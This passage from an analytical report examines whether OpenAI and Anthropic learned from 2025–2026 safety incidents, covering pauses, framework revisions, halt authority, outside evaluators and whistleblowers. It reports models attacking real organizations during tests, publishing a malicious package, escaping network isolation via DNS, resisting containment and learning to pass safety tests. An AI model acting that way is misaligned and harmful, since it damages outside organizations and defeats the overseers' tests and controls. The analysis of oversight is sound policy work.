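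The replacement's success in the company's tests is reassuring only if the tests can still detect the problem. Suppose an attempt to fix a model works half the time, and a fixed model passes the test 90% of the time while an unfixed one passes 20% of the time. A model that passes has an 82% chance of being fixed. But if the company used similar tests in training, an unfixed model might learn to pass 60% of the time, and a model that passes would have only a 60% chance of being fixed. A company can reduce this problem by keeping some tests away from the people who train the model, or by having outsiders write them.

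### Anthropic's review and partial freeze

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the misbehavior that might make such a pause necessary. But Anthropic's models had also attacked real organizations during tests. The company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three incidents. The Chinese article attributes them to a mistake in isolating the tests from the internet. Lemieux and Abouzeid count four incidents, including one in which a model published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed.

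At a rate of three in 141,000, someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had only about a 2% chance of seeing any of the incidents. Anthropic found them by searching the whole record, and two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic deserves credit for the search, but because the incidents were so easy to miss, their apparent absence beforehand had been very weak evidence about its guardrails.

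In response, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the setup of some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training, according to the same Chinese article. Moving that many engineers probably slowed work on products. The effect of the pause is harder to judge, because a company can stop non-essential training without delaying its most important models.

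### What made the companies act

| Decision | Trigger | Time to act | What the company gave up | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Users' experience of the model | About three days | One update | The previous version |
| Research model, July 2026 | An attack on another company | About seven weeks after the first sighting of trouble | A model it never meant to sell | New training methods |
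| August pause | The attack and a test of Astra's hacking ability | Weeks after the attack | Two weeks of some training | Preparations to release Astra |
| September pause | An internal alert | Under three hours for the run, up to five days for the rest | One run and up to 11 days | Training without internet access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed alignment tests | Before release | An October release | GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
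| Anthropic's freeze | A review of past tests | Not public | Some training and product work | Not public |

OpenAI responded quickly to the public harm from GPT-4o, partly because millions of people could see the problem and reversing it was easy. In July, the harm occurred on another company's servers, and OpenAI had to work out that its own models were responsible. The internal alert in September and the failed tests of GPT-6.1 were better triggers for action because they did not depend on someone outside the company being hurt first.

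Disclosures by outsiders seem to have changed OpenAI's reporting more than the systems it built. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed, although it resembled the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the field had no clear standard for reporting such behavior and promised to change its approach. By late October, it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity connected with its agents.

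The DNS escape was a sufficient reason for the September pause, but outside pressure and concern for its reputation may also have influenced OpenAI. The company announced the pause within hours of disclosing several other incidents, and of a report by the research group Transluce that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website.

Legal threats are the hardest trigger to assess. The Senate was investigating the Hugging Face breach, and *OpenAI tightens controls*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. Neither forced OpenAI to pause, and OpenAI did not cite either as its reason. The law can also discourage slowing down. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow development helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, since competitors who agree to produce less can violate antitrust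 law.

These comparisons depend on what the companies chose to publish. A failed test may become news if it delays a release, but probably will not if managers explain it away. The public record is therefore weak evidence of how often a bad result changes a plan.

### Whether the belief in speed has changed

OpenAI has clearly revised individual models, its safeguards and parts of its schedule. It is less clear whether its leaders still believe they can safely develop more powerful models at close to full speed.

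OpenAI's statements suggest some change. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote the company as doubting that the industry can "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In September, Willison (2026) quoted Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, as saying that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki hoped the industry would slow down. But "for much longer" still allows scaling at maximum speed for now, and OpenAI could hope for an industry slowdown while waiting for other companies to slow down first.

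OpenAI's actions are better evidence, and they support two readings. In its favor, the company paused twice, discarded a training run, held back its largest run and cancelled a release. During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, says the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases. OpenAI would have had little reason to accept these losses and delays if it had learned nothing.

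Critics can point to how soon the work resumed. Axios wrote in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or pausing some work but that "neither is stopping". The September escape came 33 days after OpenAI described its stronger network controls. OpenAI also chose the tests that determined when it could continue, as it had before July.

Mowshowitz makes a broader criticism in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* (thezvi), about an internal deployment that OpenAI paused in July to build new safeguards. He praises the pause and OpenAI's openness about it, but argues that people have become numb to misaligned models and respond only when the misbehavior interferes with a planned deployment. If he is right, a developer could fix every incident and still be normalizing the underlying problem. The shelving of GPT-6.1 fits his description because the misbehavior stood in the way of a release.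 The September pause fits it less well, since the model was internal and OpenAI stopped work on others too.

A short pause can still be a serious response. If OpenAI could close the DNS gap and test the repair in 11 days, a longer pause would have delayed work without improving the repair. The length matters more if models keep trying to get around their restrictions, because closing one gap does not change that behavior. The new training run was the part of the response meant to change it, and a few days of security testing could not show whether that training would work.

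Competition gives OpenAI a reason to keep pauses short even if its leaders have changed their minds. On December 1, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) described the company's proposal for limits that would require every developer to show at each threshold that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI said its own pause had hurt its competitive position. Proposing a common rule is some evidence that it is sincere about this, but the proposal left undecided the first threshold and how developers would pass it, so OpenAI gave up little by supporting it.

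Some employees at AI companies are less confident about the safety of their models than the companies' public plans suggest. Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others said training should stop.

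OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The employees' views do not come from a survey, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the employees know things that outsiders don't, and many would probably gain financially from a release.

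Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect customers from a dangerous product but cost the companies a great deal of revenue. However, internal research models were behind both the July intrusion and the September escape, so a company that cancelled every release and kept training would still face the danger that led to the pauses.

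## Written safety commitments and who can enforce them

OpenAI decided for itself when its pauses could end, and Anthropic decided how much of its training to freeze. Both had published safety frameworks to try to limit such discretion. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

A written safety commitment should prevent escalation by defining in advance what counts as bad news. Suppose a company promises not to release a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until it has strong protections against misuse. If a later model has this ability, managers who want to release it without those protections must break or rewrite a public rule, which is harder than explaining away a test result. But this works only if managers can't easily dispute whether the model has the ability,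 and if rewriting the rule is harder than obeying it.

### How the two policies changed

Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is its Preparedness Framework. Most of the history below comes from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and from OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Date | Company and version | Main changes |
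|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | First version |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Rated models by risk and barred release above "medium" |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Full testing every six months instead of three, and a reasoned case in place of tests fixed in advance |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | New thresholds, but no more promise to define the next level's tests ahead of time |
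| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", and a clause about rivals |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Separates the company's own plans from advice for the industry |
| April–May 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 to 3.3 | Confirms that it may pause in other cases, lets trustees request outside review, revises a weapons threshold |
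| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Announces a rewrite |

Anthropic made the largest change to its policy in February 2026. It had previously promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, whatever its competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated that promise. Anthropic now says it cannot commit to following its recommendations for the industry if other companies do not.

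Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors. They cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research, for instance by doubling the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when Anthropic would be under the most pressure to continue.

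*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a November 10 stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than on its current models. The policy did not require Anthropic to delay anything if a rival with weaker safeguards was close behind.

On November 30, Anthropic nonetheless announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's recent steps as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). So a company can do more than its policy requires, but it can also reverse a voluntary step without breaking a promise.

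OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and called it a "living document" (OpenAI, 2023). Fortune (2025) reports that the company had originally said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Since April 2025, it has been able to release a model with High capability if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also needs such safeguards during development. The change is smaller than it sounds because the old rating also took safeguards into account.

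The clause about rivals more clearly loosened OpenAI's commitments. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival.

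OpenAI could weaken its safeguards considerably and still be more protective than a careless rival. Suppose its safeguards stop 99% of attacks and the rival's stop 90%. If OpenAI dropped to 91%, it would still be more protective, but nine times as many attacks would get through as before. The condition about overall risk ought to rule this out, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

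### Four conditions and a test

In a September 2026 paper, Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers show all four conditions that precede normalization of deviance. Commercial and national competition makes safety work look like delay. Companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety, so each release lowers the standard for the next. Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases. Companies define, run and enforce the tests that are supposed to restrain them.

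The Hugging Face incident supports the points about competition and lost information. The point about oversight needs rewording, because AI developers never had strong regulators whose independence could erode, and oversight was growing by late 2026.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their comparison with earlier disasters: AI systems fail less visibly than O-rings, AI companies are more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing was, and their comparison treats company and government programs too much alike. Awareness could help a company, but they argue it won't be enough if the same pressures remain.

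Their test, described earlier, counts revisions that follow safety evidence as learning and those that follow competitive events as drift. They also expect a learning company to clarify or strengthen its thresholds, and a drifting one to use more permissive language and entrench its clauses about rivals.

When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval between evaluations to six months. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. Anthropic learned this from experience, and nothing suggests that a competitor prompted the change. But it loosened the rule right after missing the deadline, which is also what a gradual weakening of its commitments would look like.

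OpenAI's April 2025 revision looks more like drift because it added a clause about rivals. The Decoder notes that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. But the revision also added reports on safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes it, saying it "isn't much of a commitment", but also says it deals much better with misaligned models used inside the company.

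Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety commitments is the strongest candidate for drift. The company weakened its central promise and gave competition as the reason, but conceded that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead. Two weeks earlier, it had said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated research. This made it more likely that the rule, which had so far been easy to follow, would become hard to follow.

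Even so, no particular competitive event explains the timing. Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy in response to more than two years' experience of its benefits and shortcomings. The new version also added duties, including public reports every three to six months on the risks of the company's models.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its safety rules, after the Hugging Face incident and its warning about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the rewrite with both. The timing suggests that OpenAI was learning, but it was also changing the rules as a model reached their highest level for the first time. Whether this was learning depends on whether the new rules are stricter.

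Timing alone will rarely show whether a rival's release or a new safety finding prompted a company to revise its safety commitments. Suppose releases and findings each arrive at random, about once a month. Any revision would then have a 63% chance of coming within a month after a release, and the same chance for a finding. About 40% of revisions would follow both. The two companies had completed only nine revisions between them, too few to distinguish a pattern from coincidence.

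A more revealing test would be whether a company loosens a rule just before the rule would burden it. The February rewrite looks bad on this test, but Anthropic's July 2026 revision looks better. In July, the company raised its research threshold by requiring AI to speed up overall progress, not just offset a slowdown from other causes. Four months later, it announced that it had met the threshold anyway.

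### The case for flexible rules

Anthropic argues that tests fixed in advance can miss new dangers or set off false alarms, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. It also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future models. These objections are reasonable, since a company that kept using an outdated test because its policy specified that test would be putting the policy ahead of safety.

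Anthropic also argues that if it paused while competitors continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is harder to assess because, as with the five companies described earlier, it could be true for each company and still leave the public worse off when all of them act on it.

Flexible goals can still influence a company. Anthropic had called its roadmap goals public aims rather than hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed one of them, a goal for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, on October 6, 2026, nearly three months early. But this was a research project Anthropic wanted to finish, so its completion is little evidence of whether the company would keep a promise that required it to stop.

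Clinical trial monitors use judgment, but they work outside the team running the trial. Similarly, AI companies could update their own testing methods while someone outside the company decides whether the evidence is good enough to continue.

### Who can order a halt

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts gives its on-call staff the most immediate power to stop work. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's systems now automatically stop a job when they detect that a model has reached the internet, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September, stopping a run took hours.

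A faster shutdown helps only once someone has decided to use it. It is harder to decide whether a model is safe enough for its next stage when there is no alarm. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, but in September it described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyze than aircraft or nuclear plants. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence, but under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leaders can reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those leaders.

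At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway, it also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to hold the company to its public mission. The extra approval is a useful check on the argument that competition makes stopping pointless.

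Anthropic must also get an outside review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. But the report can cover models already on sale, and reviewers have 30 days to comment after receiving it, so their criticism may come too late to affect a release.

Both companies now also let outside evaluators work inside the company. Nolan (2026) reported Anthropic's plan in September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like that of employees. It compared them to bank examiners, but METR can only publish what it finds, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change.

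OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The company's rules for them cover disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with employees.

| Who | What they can see | What they can publish | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's on-call staff | Alerts from work that OpenAI monitors | No public role | Work that triggers a severe alert |
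| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | No public role | Nothing, since leaders make the final decision |
| Anthropic's board and trust | Full risk reports | The trust can request a public outside review | A plan that depends heavily on rivals' risks |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Much of what employees see | Their own reports, with narrow redactions | No announced power |
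| OpenAI's four assessors | Material within an agreed scope | Their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | No announced power |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Terms not yet public | Terms not yet public | No announced power |

These arrangements are an improvement on earlier ones. Four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but each approved which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. After the Hugging Face incident, METR asked for broader access that would let investigators run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Interviews matter most for questions about escalation, which the transcripts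 from that incident could not answer.

The newest outside check comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, so auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

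A public report that a company has ignored a serious danger could still lead to a halt by alarming its customers, investors or regulators. But this takes time, and an evaluator who sees a dangerous run can't stop it the same day. Barkett and colleagues recommend giving the power to halt to people who do not answer to those responsible for releases, and requiring evidence of safety before each new stage. The outside evaluators are independent but can't halt a run, and the on-call staff who can halt one work for the company.

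Both companies have asked governments to do more. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release and support independent assessments. Amodei proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with limits on the speed of development. He considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. He does not say which test results would lead Anthropic to stop, so the promise is only a statement of intent.

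### Employees who object

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who will speak to them frankly. At the start of October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members: Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager. Korbak had also been METR's technical contact.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports different accounts of the firings from the two sides. OpenAI said the three team members had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not publish the details or link the dismissals to METR or the investigation.

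Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to the email for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about Astra to a news site and said the abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak.

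The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to publish the details. But staff can't tell what to avoid if they don't know why OpenAI dismissed the three, and some may decide it is safest to tell outsiders nothing. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end or restrict METR's work. OpenAI named METR as an embedded assessor the next month, so it did not end that work.

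Anthropic has written more of its protections into its policy. Employees can report violations anonymously, and if a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, a board member must be among those who receive it. The company also promises not to retaliate and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. These protections cover departures from the policy, so they no longer apply to promises that Anthropic has removed from it.

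California law provides some protection that companies can't rewrite. According to TensorFeed, the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026, and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. The act protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

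That puts the burden of proof on the company, but the law might not help the three OpenAI employees. In the published accounts, none of them says the company fired them for reporting to officials or superiors, and METR is a private group. The law would probably not cover milder doubts either, such as the testers' feeling that something was off about GPT-4o.

The act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1m per violation. But the companies write the frameworks, so they can reduce their legal risk by promising less. Both companies cover legal compliance in documents separate from their broader safety policies. OpenAI (2026) published its compliance document in May and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. California may therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears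 only in the company's broader policy.
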